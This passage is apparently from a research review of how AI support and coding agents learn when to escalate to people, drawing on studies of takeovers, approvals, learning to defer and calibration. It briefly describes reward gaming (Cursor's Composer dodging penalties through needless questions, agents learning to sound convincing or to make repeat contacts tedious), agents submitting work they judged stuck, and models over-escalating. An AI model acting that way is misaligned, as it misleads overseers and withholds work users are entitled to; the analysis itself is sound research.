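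Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled alone, to see where the agent did badly. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program escalated for technical reasons | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
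| Program escalated because of the customer's emotion | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

The changes in duration given here differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. For chats without escalation, for example, they report a fall of 64.6%, but that coefficient corresponds to a fall of 48%.

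After technical escalations, workers took longer than colleagues who had handled the whole chat, but their ratings and repeat contacts were about the same. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. They also tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's frustration had built up, while technical escalations and workers' own takeovers came much earlier.

About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from the 35% of chats that the agent finished alone, without a program or a worker escalating them. This estimate weights each group's fall by its share of the chats, which gives a total of 0.45, close to the 0.41 in the randomised comparison. A model trained on takeovers would treat all the chats that the agent finished alone as successes.

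### What matching can and cannot show

The matched chats were similar in the type of problem, the customer's history, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. So differences in how angry customers were at the start or what kind of problem they had don't by themselves explain why the emotional escalations did worse.

But Alibaba randomised which workers had an agent, not which chats a worker took over. A customer who will lose patience halfway through can send the same first message as one who will stay calm. The matched chats probably include many calm customers, so some of the 0.93 fall in ratings may come from customers who would have given anyone a low rating. Ratings for the chats without escalation were still 0.86 lower, even though this bias should make the agent look better there, because those chats went smoothly enough to trigger no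 alert.

Wang and colleagues argue that stepping in early limits the damage, since workers' own takeovers had better results than emotional escalations. The gap in repeat contacts, about 9 percentage points, is too large to be chance, but the gap in ratings could be chance because only a few hundred customers in these two groups left a rating. Even the gap in repeat contacts doesn't prove that timing matters, since workers may have chosen chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could test whether timing matters by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an alert.

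Wang and colleagues also suggest that workers gave up on customers who were already angry. After an emotional escalation, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other two kinds of handover, but a difference of about one message is weak evidence of giving up. They also took part in 43% of the chat's exchanges, compared with 60% to 65% after the other kinds, but some of that difference arises because they joined later.

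Whether the chats left to the agent count as failures depends on which of the two quality measures is used. Judged by repeat contacts, the agent did as well as people and was right to keep these chats, but its ratings were almost as low as in the emotional escalations. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's way of communicating rather than to unsolved problems. That is plausible, but only about one customer in six left a rating, and customers who didn't come back may have given up.

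The labels also come from different sources. Programs escalated 53% of the chats, so a model trained on those decisions would mostly learn to copy Alibaba's existing alerts. Only the 12% that workers took over reflect a person's judgement. Workers also had reasons not to take over. They had about three chats open at once, and Alibaba paid them for the agent's chats by volume, whether or not they took over. Taking over meant more work for the same pay, so workload affected these records too.

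### Interruptions depend on how people supervise

Programmers who work with coding agents provide much larger records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn off these requests or interrupt the agent while it worked.

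People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users interrupt the agent nearly twice as often as new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a better explanation than the agent being nearly twice as bad for experienced users, which is what a company would conclude if it counted every interruption as an error. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Counting interruptions would be misleading in the same way on a support desk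 where one supervisor approved every refund and another stepped in only when something went wrong.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and reacting to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. Claude sorted these reasons, so the percentages are approximate. A support desk could collect more reliable data by asking people for a reason each time they take over, so that it doesn't record a failure when the person was simply quicker.

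Fewer interventions can mean that an agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, the fall could equally have meant that people had stopped paying attention.

Claude Code can also stop to ask the user a question. In Anthropic's data, it did this more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

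Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. The two studies cover different users and may not count the same stops, so they don't establish how often the agent asks.

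Baumann and colleagues also found that after the agent had finished a turn, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of their prompts, as judged by a language model. A log of interruptions alone would therefore miss about nine in ten objections. A support supervisor may likewise let the agent finish and then correct its refund the next day. To capture such cases, a company has to link later corrections to the original chat.

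### Approval out of habit

A company might hope to get the opposite label, that the agent was right, from the steps people approve. There are many records of these approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% in August.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people would miss a dangerous one. To test whether they would, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

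Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the harmless ones. If they approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, the chance that an approved command is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) = 0.9%.

The chance that a command was harmful was 1% before review, so an approval adds almost no information. A rejection adds more because it raises the chance to about 4%, but most rejected commands would still be harmless.

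The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with automatic checks. But people also describe the habit in their real work. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they often approve requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

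Users are more critical of larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some rejections will reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently read the plans. A support desk may therefore learn more if a supervisor judges the agent's plan for a difficult refund once than if they are asked to approve every look-up.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking whether people actually review the proposals they approve by measuring how long they take and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends inserting wrong proposals, which the system blocks from taking effect. A company could use the results to decide whose approvals to keep as training labels.

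### Predicting when a person will step in

One way to use records of takeovers is to train a model to predict when a person would step in, and have the agent ask for help at that point. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues tried this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), with 20 people who carried out 400 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or override. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to express preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to operate menus or pages the agent couldn't handle.

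People differed greatly in how they intervened. Some rarely did, some alternated with the agent throughout, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, so differences between tasks can't fully explain these styles. Guo and colleagues left the first group's records out of the training data because they contained no interventions to learn from.

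The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same score as a model that never predicts an intervention. It did identify some of the moments when people intervened, with an F1 score for interventions of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for predicting one at every step. The dataset had only 1,247 training steps, so a larger one might improve these results.

Sixteen people then used an agent that asked for help when the model predicted they would step in. Their ratings were 36.8% higher than those an earlier agent had received. But 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison doesn't reliably show how much the predictions helped.

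*Hedwig* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding. Its agent is meant to learn from a developer's past responses when to involve that developer. This makes sense when the aim is to suit the user, but it works less well when an error would harm someone else, because an agent that learns from an inattentive supervisor will learn not to ask.

### Penalising what led to a takeover

Takeovers can also teach an agent to avoid the situations that made them necessary. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person supervising a self-driving car who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the person would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to slow down much earlier.

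The method uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which lead to the highest total reward. Each step gets a reward of 0, except the step just before a person intervenes, which gets −1. The agent needs no other measure of success, and the person only has to notice that something is going wrong, not demonstrate the best action.

The penalty also affects earlier steps, because the agent learns to value each action by the rewards that follow it. Suppose a support agent asks for an order number, misreads it and promises a refund on the wrong order, and then a supervisor takes over. If each step back reduces the penalty by a tenth, the promise gets −1, the misreading −0.9 and the request for the number −0.81. But asking for an order number usually leads to a good result. If a takeover follows in only 5% of chats, the average penalty for asking is about 0.04. Misreading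 the number leads to a takeover far more often, so the agent learns to avoid misreading it but still asks for it.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using programs of varying skill to make the corrections. The table shows the results with the least skilled correctors, on a scale where a good controller scores 100.

| Task | Corrector's own score | Copying the corrections | Penalty, well-timed interventions | Penalty, random interventions |
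|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

The agents far outperformed the programs that corrected them when the interventions were well timed. A separate and generally better judge of the robot's actions determined the timing. When the interventions came at random, most of the advantage disappeared on the first two tasks. Results also worsened as the judge became less accurate.

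The method also worked with a person. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

A person watching a robot arm can see the peg miss the hole, but a wrong answer about bereavement fares is hard to tell from a right one. An agent trained to avoid takeovers could therefore learn to sound convincing to supervisors instead of learning the fare rules. Luo and colleagues also point out that the agent has to act in the real world while it learns, which on a support desk means practising on customers.

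This training mainly improves how the agent does the task, but it could also help the agent decide when to escalate. If later penalties count in full and each chat has at most one takeover, an action's average penalty equals the chance that a takeover will follow. The cost rule could use this as the chance of an error if supervisors caught every error and took over only when there was one. If they caught half of all errors, whatever the type, the desk could escalate when the chance of a takeover exceeded 5% instead of 10%. If they missed mainly the convincing errors, changing the threshold would not correct the estimate.

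*UniIntervene* (2026), a later robotics method, has the system itself determine when an intervention is needed. It estimates whether the robot's current actions will lead to progress. When the estimated risk is too high, a second program tries to return the robot to a useful position. The training goal includes a penalty for each human intervention.

Cursor, a coding tool company, trained a language agent on users' reactions, and the results show why such penalties matter. It based part of the reward for the agent's model, Composer, on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

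A support agent that is penalized for takeovers but not for escalations has the same incentive. At the example desk, it could avoid every penalty by escalating all 10,000 tickets, at a cost of 200,000 in specialists' time. Its training therefore has to penalize each escalation too.

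## Training on outcomes and costs

An agent trained on takeovers learns when a supervisor would step in. A company can instead train it to predict whether its own answer will be right, then use the cost rule to decide whether to escalate. The agent then doesn't learn the staff's fears and habits, because it isn't trained to match their past escalation decisions. But the company has to find out which answers were right, and ordinary logs rarely record that.

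### Comparing the agent with the specialist

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer because earlier methods did not account for who receives the cases a model passes on. It gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Earlier methods would have the model pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

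Training therefore tries to reduce the cost of the agent and the specialist together. For each ticket, let a be the agent's answer, m the specialist's answer and y the right one. Let r be 1 if the agent escalates and 0 if it goes on alone. A bracket such as [a ≠ y] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The ticket then costs

(1 − r) × c_w × [a ≠ y] + r × (c_l + c_w × [m ≠ y]),

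and training looks for the way of choosing r that makes the average as low as possible. Suppose a desk has 100 tickets of each of three kinds and knows how often the agent and a specialist get them right. With an error cost of 200 and a review cost of 20, the totals are:

| Kind of ticket | Agent right | Specialist right | Cost if the agent keeps them | Cost if it escalates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
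| Refund calculation | 97 | 99 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Photograph of a receipt | 70 | 98 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Dispute over an old contract | 60 | 65 | 8,000 | 9,000 |

The best policy is to escalate only the photographs, at a total cost of 11,000. An agent that escalated whenever its own chance of being right was below 90% would also escalate the disputes, which specialists understand only slightly better than it does, and the total would be 12,000. If staff escalate calculations and disputes but read the photographs themselves, an agent that copied them would cost 17,200, more than escalating everything (13,600) or nothing (14,600).

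*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a policy with ordinary tools. The method adds "escalate" to the answers a model can give. Each training case raises the model's score for the right answer, and also for "escalate" if the expert got that case right. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. A fully trained model would give its best answer a score of 0.6/1.9, or 32%, and "escalate" a score of 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so it would escalate. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this method leads to the best decisions when reviews are free, and a review cost is easy to add.

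They also recommend training answering and escalation together, so that a small model that can't learn everything can concentrate on the areas where the expert is weaker. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) points out that this joint training is rarely possible with a large language model that a company rents. It suggests choosing experts who suit the model instead, for example by testing mathematicians only on problems that require ingenuity. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) studies another option, two-stage learning to defer, which leaves the answering model unchanged and trains only the part that decides whether to escalate.

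### Three answers for the same ticket

To fill in a table like the one above, a company needs the agent's answer, the specialist's answer and the right answer for the same tickets. An ordinary log has the specialist's answer only for escalated tickets and never has the agent's answer.

The agent's answer is the easiest to get, because the company can run the agent on old tickets. This works well for single questions but less well for long conversations, where the customer's later messages were replies to a clerk who may have asked something the agent wouldn't have. The right answer can come from independent reviewers, if they wrote it down when they judged the ticket. If the company treats the specialist's answer as the right one, specialists will seem never to be wrong, and the agent will escalate disputes that specialists can't settle either.

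Human answers have been scarce since the field began. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data because real decision data was hard to obtain. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes the need for many experts' answers as a practical barrier and fills the gaps with predicted answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* also needs each expert's recent results to track changes such as fatigue. A support desk can start more simply by having specialists answer a few hundred tickets with known answers and estimating their accuracy on each kind of ticket.

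### Eight models decide whether to escalate

Language models can also decide whether to escalate themselves, if they can accurately estimate their chance of being right and weigh it against the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both abilities in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. In each case, the right answer was what a person had decided, so a model that predicted a loan refusal was right if the lender had refused, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan.

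Cases usually came with a hint about how predictable they were, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint to see how sure each model needed to be before acting on its prediction. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

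This implied threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value over 100% means the model would escalate most cases even if the hint gave its prediction a 100% chance of being right. Model size did not predict the threshold, since GPT-5-nano is smaller than GPT-5-mini but had a threshold of 91%. On a fifth task, moral dilemmas involving driverless cars, the six models tested escalated most cases with or without a hint.

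The models weren't given the costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that doesn't set a threshold gets whichever one its model happens to have. At the example desk, a model with a threshold of 53% would keep tickets that it gets right only 60% of the time. Each of those tickets would cost 80 on average, while a review costs 20.

To measure confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and checked which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of comments. The measure is indirect because it assumes that a model's own belief about its accuracy affects escalation in the same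 way as a figure in the prompt. Several models' escalation rates also didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose, so a straight line fits them only roughly.

Next, they told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model then made the right choice, given the accuracy stated in the hint.

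| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither providing the costs nor allowing extra reasoning helped much alone. Extra reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. With both changes, it could reason about what the costs implied.

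### A model that learned the rule but not its own limits

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to calculate the expected cost of acting from the accuracy in the hint and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases with the original wording, across six cost ratios from 2 to 50. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

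When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% score overstates how well the model could estimate its own accuracy. A program that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8, 10, 20 and 50. If the true accuracy on a case was between 50% and 75%, the program would be wrong only at a ratio of 4, so it would score five out of six, or 83%, without using any information about the case. The trained model's score also fell at a ratio of 4, to between 48% and 68%.

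So the model learned to apply the cost rule to a number someone gave it. That is the easy part, since a company can program the rule in one line. The number has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate model trained on reviewed tickets to predict when the agent will be wrong.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, argues for keeping this estimate separate from the costs. If reviews become more expensive, the company can then change one number without retraining. Shaikh also proves that when the threshold is set correctly, errors in the estimate raise the average cost by at most their average size times the error cost. At the example desk, estimates that are off by 0.05 on average add at most 10 per ticket. The worst errors occur when the agent is confident and wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in a simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%,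 and the agent escalated less often even though it needed more help.

Good calibration isn't enough either. An agent that is right on 90% of tickets and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which tickets to escalate. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This agent would score 0.09, while one that reported 100% whenever it was right and 0% whenever it was wrong would score 0.

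Another approach builds the costs into the agent's training. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for stopping and handing over. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an escalation 0.9, the agent does best to escalate when its chance of being right is below 0.9. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the reward for declining is instead roughly one minus the model's estimated chance of being right, so the model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold would be far too low for the example desk. Building the costs into training also means retraining the agent if they change.

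### Learning from reviews when specialists are busy

Once the agent is in use, its log has selective labels too, because specialists check only the tickets it escalates. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social media, where a long queue also delays the moderators' verdicts.

Selective labels can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the agent gets a certain kind of ticket right 80% of the time, which is too low to skip human review. There is still a 33% chance that the first five reviews all find its answer correct. An agent that trusted this result would stop escalating such tickets, so it would get no more reviews that could correct the mistake. An agent that underrates its answers will correct its mistake, because it keeps escalating tickets and getting verdicts on them.

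*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trap by using a deliberately low estimate of the agent's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. Over 10,000 tickets, the paper's formula would estimate an accuracy of only about 10% after five correct answers out of five. With a threshold of 0.9 and no queue, the agent would need 109 correct answers in a row before it could keep that kind of ticket. A less cautious version worked better in the paper's tests.

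Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions, with two small Qwen models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. This was a poor guide on the medical questions, where the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. They compared each policy's cost with that of an ideal policy given these accuracies in advance. On the medical questions, a policy that treated the models' confidence as their chance of being right had an extra cost 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, it did about as well as the original, more cautious method.

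Their policy also accounts for the queue. In the tests, a review cost a quarter as much as an error, which would give a threshold of 75% if experts answered immediately. Because a new question usually had to wait, the threshold never exceeded about 69%, and it fell further as the queue grew. The method assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy doesn't change.

A real agent's accuracy changes because companies update their models and products. A support desk can track these changes by sending specialists a random share of the tickets that the agent would otherwise keep. Reviewing 2% of 8,500 kept tickets takes 170 reviews and costs 3,400. If the agent is right on 95% of these tickets and specialists see them before the customer gets an answer, the reviews also prevent errors that would have cost about 1,700.

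The reviews can easily be worth the remaining 1,700. Suppose 200 of the kept tickets involve a new discount that the agent gets right only 60% of the time. Keeping them costs 12,000 more than escalating them. A 2% sample would include about four of these tickets, with an 87% chance of at least one error. An error would be a reason to review more of them, though four tickets are too few to measure the agent's accuracy on the discount.

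Random selection also makes the results usable for training. As with the adjudicated labels, each reviewed ticket needs a weight, here 50, because it represents 50 kept tickets. The company can lower the random share when specialists are busy, as long as it records the share and adjusts the weights. The share shouldn't drop to zero, or the agent will learn nothing about the tickets that arrive at busy times.

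A specialist can also review randomly chosen answers after the customer has received them. The agent learns just as much from these reviews, and they can wait until the specialist is less busy, but any error will already have reached the customer.

The best time to ask is harder to find when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that it depends on all the questions already waiting as well as on how unsure each agent is. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, because it can carry on until the answer arrives and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself first. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how much pairs of tasks would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules. Some companies already make simpler adjustments. The restaurant booking service OpenTable,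 for example, can change its customer service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are scarce.

### Escalating in the middle of a task

An agent on a long task can update its estimate at every step and hand over as soon as continuing looks worse than escalating. Waiting takes time but brings more evidence, so the best threshold for escalating can change from step to step.

Shaikh tried a simpler version with one fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks. A small model did the work and could hand over to a larger model, not to a person. Handing over midway solved about 75% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the small model alone, and used slightly less computing. Letting the small model finish each task before deciding whether to hand over gave the same result but took about 40% more computing.

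The saving would matter less with a human specialist, whose time costs far more than an agent's computing. At the start of a task, the estimate also distinguished future successes from failures no better than chance, though it improved steadily until the end.

A support agent therefore has good reason to gather evidence before escalating, unless its next step can't be undone. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents stop when they should, gives no credit to an agent that takes an irreversible step and expresses doubt afterwards. A support agent can look up an order before escalating and lose only a few seconds, but escalating after it issues a refund is too late.

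### Coding agents that learn to ask

Programming tasks are convenient for training agents to ask for help because tests can show whether the finished code works. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for these details.

With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for them, it solved about 39%, the best result of the four models tested. The best result on the software tasks was around 10%. The four models, since replaced by newer ones, failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, so estimating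 the chance of success accurately doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing detail, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of missing details it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about recognizing when details are missing.

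These rewards implicitly weigh a question's usefulness against the human attention it takes. Counting only the rewards for individual questions, the agent gains by asking whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. A company whose specialists are expensive would want a higher threshold. Every task also had details missing, so the agent never practised on tasks that needed no questions, which make up most of the tickets on a support desk.

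In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to watch a coding agent and judge each action before it happens. They can allow the action, tell the agent to try something else, or pause the work until a person supplies information or permission. A larger model created the training labels from recorded sessions, including what happened after each action. The small models learned to predict these labels from the earlier steps alone. They raised the share of completed tasks by up to 14% on one benchmark and 10% on another.

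Hindsight made the labels better informed, but human checkers still rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. Each session also shows only what followed the action the agent took, so nobody knows whether pausing would have led to a better result. The examples of pausing for a person came largely from moments when a coding agent had asked its user a question, so the watcher learned the decision closest to escalation partly by imitating other agents.

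Imitation can still be a useful first step. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes a system that first learns from selected examples of good questions and then improves through reinforcement learning, with limits on delay and cost. Its questions go to other AI agents, but a support desk could train an agent the same way, starting with its corrected escalation records. The records would teach the agent reasonable initial habits, and training on outcomes would then adjust those habits to the agent's own strengths and weaknesses.

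Some decisions have no right answer to train on, because they depend on what the user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to write the routine parts of a program and stop where the user has an important choice to make, without trying to guess the user's goal.

### What outcomes leave out

Outcomes on a support desk are less reliable than software tests and often arrive late. Moffatt asked about bereavement fares in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled in 2024, by which time a company might have replaced its agent. Recent tickets also look safer than they are because some complaints haven't arrived yet. A company should therefore train only on tickets old enough for most complaints to have come in.

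Outcomes are noisy too. Suppose, as in the audit, that 30% of customers who get a wrong answer come back, as do 5% of the others. If the agent gets one kind of ticket wrong 12% of the time and another 2% of the time, customers will come back on 8% of the first kind and 5.5% of the second. An agent that treated each return as an error would conclude that it was at least 90% right on both kinds and escalate neither, though it should escalate the first. The audit's correction for reviewers' errors would recover the true rates of 12% and 2% only if customers were equally likely to notice every kind of error.

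An agent also learns to improve whatever the company measures. At Alibaba, the chats that the agent finished alone looked fine when judged by repeat contacts but bad when judged by customers' ratings, so what an agent learned from them would depend on the measure used. If the company counts only repeat contacts, an agent can improve its score by making it tedious for customers to come back. Having specialists review randomly chosen chats is a better basis for training because they check the answer itself. Between reviews, the company can look for problems using repeat contacts and ratings, which cost less to collect.

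An agent can't learn what it is allowed to do from outcome data, even if the data are perfect. It could learn to ignore its refund limit, for example, because customers who get large refunds rarely complain. Such limits therefore belong in written rules, and the agent should use its own estimate only for decisions that the rules leave open.

The desk should also record whether a rule or the estimate caused each escalation, as *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* provides for. Frequent escalations for lack of evidence may mean that the agent needs access to another database. If most escalations happen because the agent reached its spending limit, and specialists approve nearly all of them, a manager may decide to raise the limit, but the agent shouldn't learn to raise it by itself.

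## Testing an escalation policy before and after release

Before an agent decides on its own which tickets to keep, the company needs to estimate what those decisions will cost. At the 10,000-ticket desk, the company would pick the wrong policy if it tested the agent by comparing its decisions with the staff's past decisions. That test is easy to run because the log already contains the staff's decisions.

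| Policy | Agreement with staff | Missed escalations | Unneeded escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the staff exactly | 100% | 400 | 900 | 110,000 |
| Escalate exactly the 1,000 tickets that need it | 87% | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Never escalate | 85% | 1,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Escalate everything | 15% | 0 | 9,000 | 200,000 |

The best policy scores only two points more than never escalating, which costs ten times as much.

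Agreement with staff is an even worse test when an AI agent gets different tickets wrong than people do. The agent in the earlier example would get 800 tickets wrong, including 300 of the 1,000 that are hard for people. If it escalated exactly those 800, the cost would be only 16,000, but it would agree with the staff on about 82% of tickets, less often than an agent that never escalated.

The company therefore needs test tickets for which it knows whether the agent's own answer would be right. Independent reviewers can supply the right answers for a random sample, as long as nobody has used those tickets, or near copies of them, for training.

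### Counting missed and unneeded escalations separately

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 400 invented healthcare cases. In each case the model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward cases but failed to escalate in 32 of the 100 cases that required escalation. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, chose an acceptable action in 91% of the straightforward cases but missed 97 of the required escalations.

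The researchers then added a program that could force an escalation when certain phrases suggested danger, a contradiction or missing information. With this program, Qwen3.5-9B missed 24 escalations instead of 32, but it made 16 unneeded ones instead of 4. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed escalation is than an unneeded one. The table counts each unneeded escalation as 1.

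| Cost of a missed escalation | Total without the rules | Total with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 100 | 88 |
| 9 (the support desk) | 292 | 232 |
| 20 | 644 | 496 |

A company should choose its main ratio before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the one that makes its agent look best. Zheng and colleagues did this, with a ratio of 5 to 1. But their effective ratio is 3 to 1, because their score also awards a point for each correct decision. Catching a needed escalation is therefore worth 6 points more than missing it, and correctly keeping a case is worth 2 points more than escalating it needlessly.

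Breaking results down by type of case shows where an agent needs help. Qwen3.5-9B chose an acceptable action in 78% of cases where sources contradicted each other and in 69% of cases where a decisive fact was missing.

The rules recognised all 30 phrases they were written to find but none of the paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". A rule looking for a numb arm was triggered by "pharmacy, lot number", because those words contain "arm" and "numb". Someone who hasn't seen the rules should therefore write or choose the test cases. One of the researchers alone decided which cases needed escalation, and no clinicians checked those decisions, so the miss rates measure departures from that researcher's policy.

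A company can also use test tickets to choose the threshold, but the one that looks best on those tickets will often do worse on new ones. To allow for this, *READY or Not* (2026) picks the cheapest threshold that beats the reliability target by 5 percentage points on one set of cases, then tests that same threshold on another set.

### ChatGPT Health and the physicians

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as test results. The study also varied details about the patient, and collected 960 responses in total. Three physicians had independently used clinical guidelines to set the right urgency for each case.

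In the cases with a single right answer, the tool was right about two-thirds of the time. It did best, at 93%, on patients who needed a doctor within weeks. But in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home.

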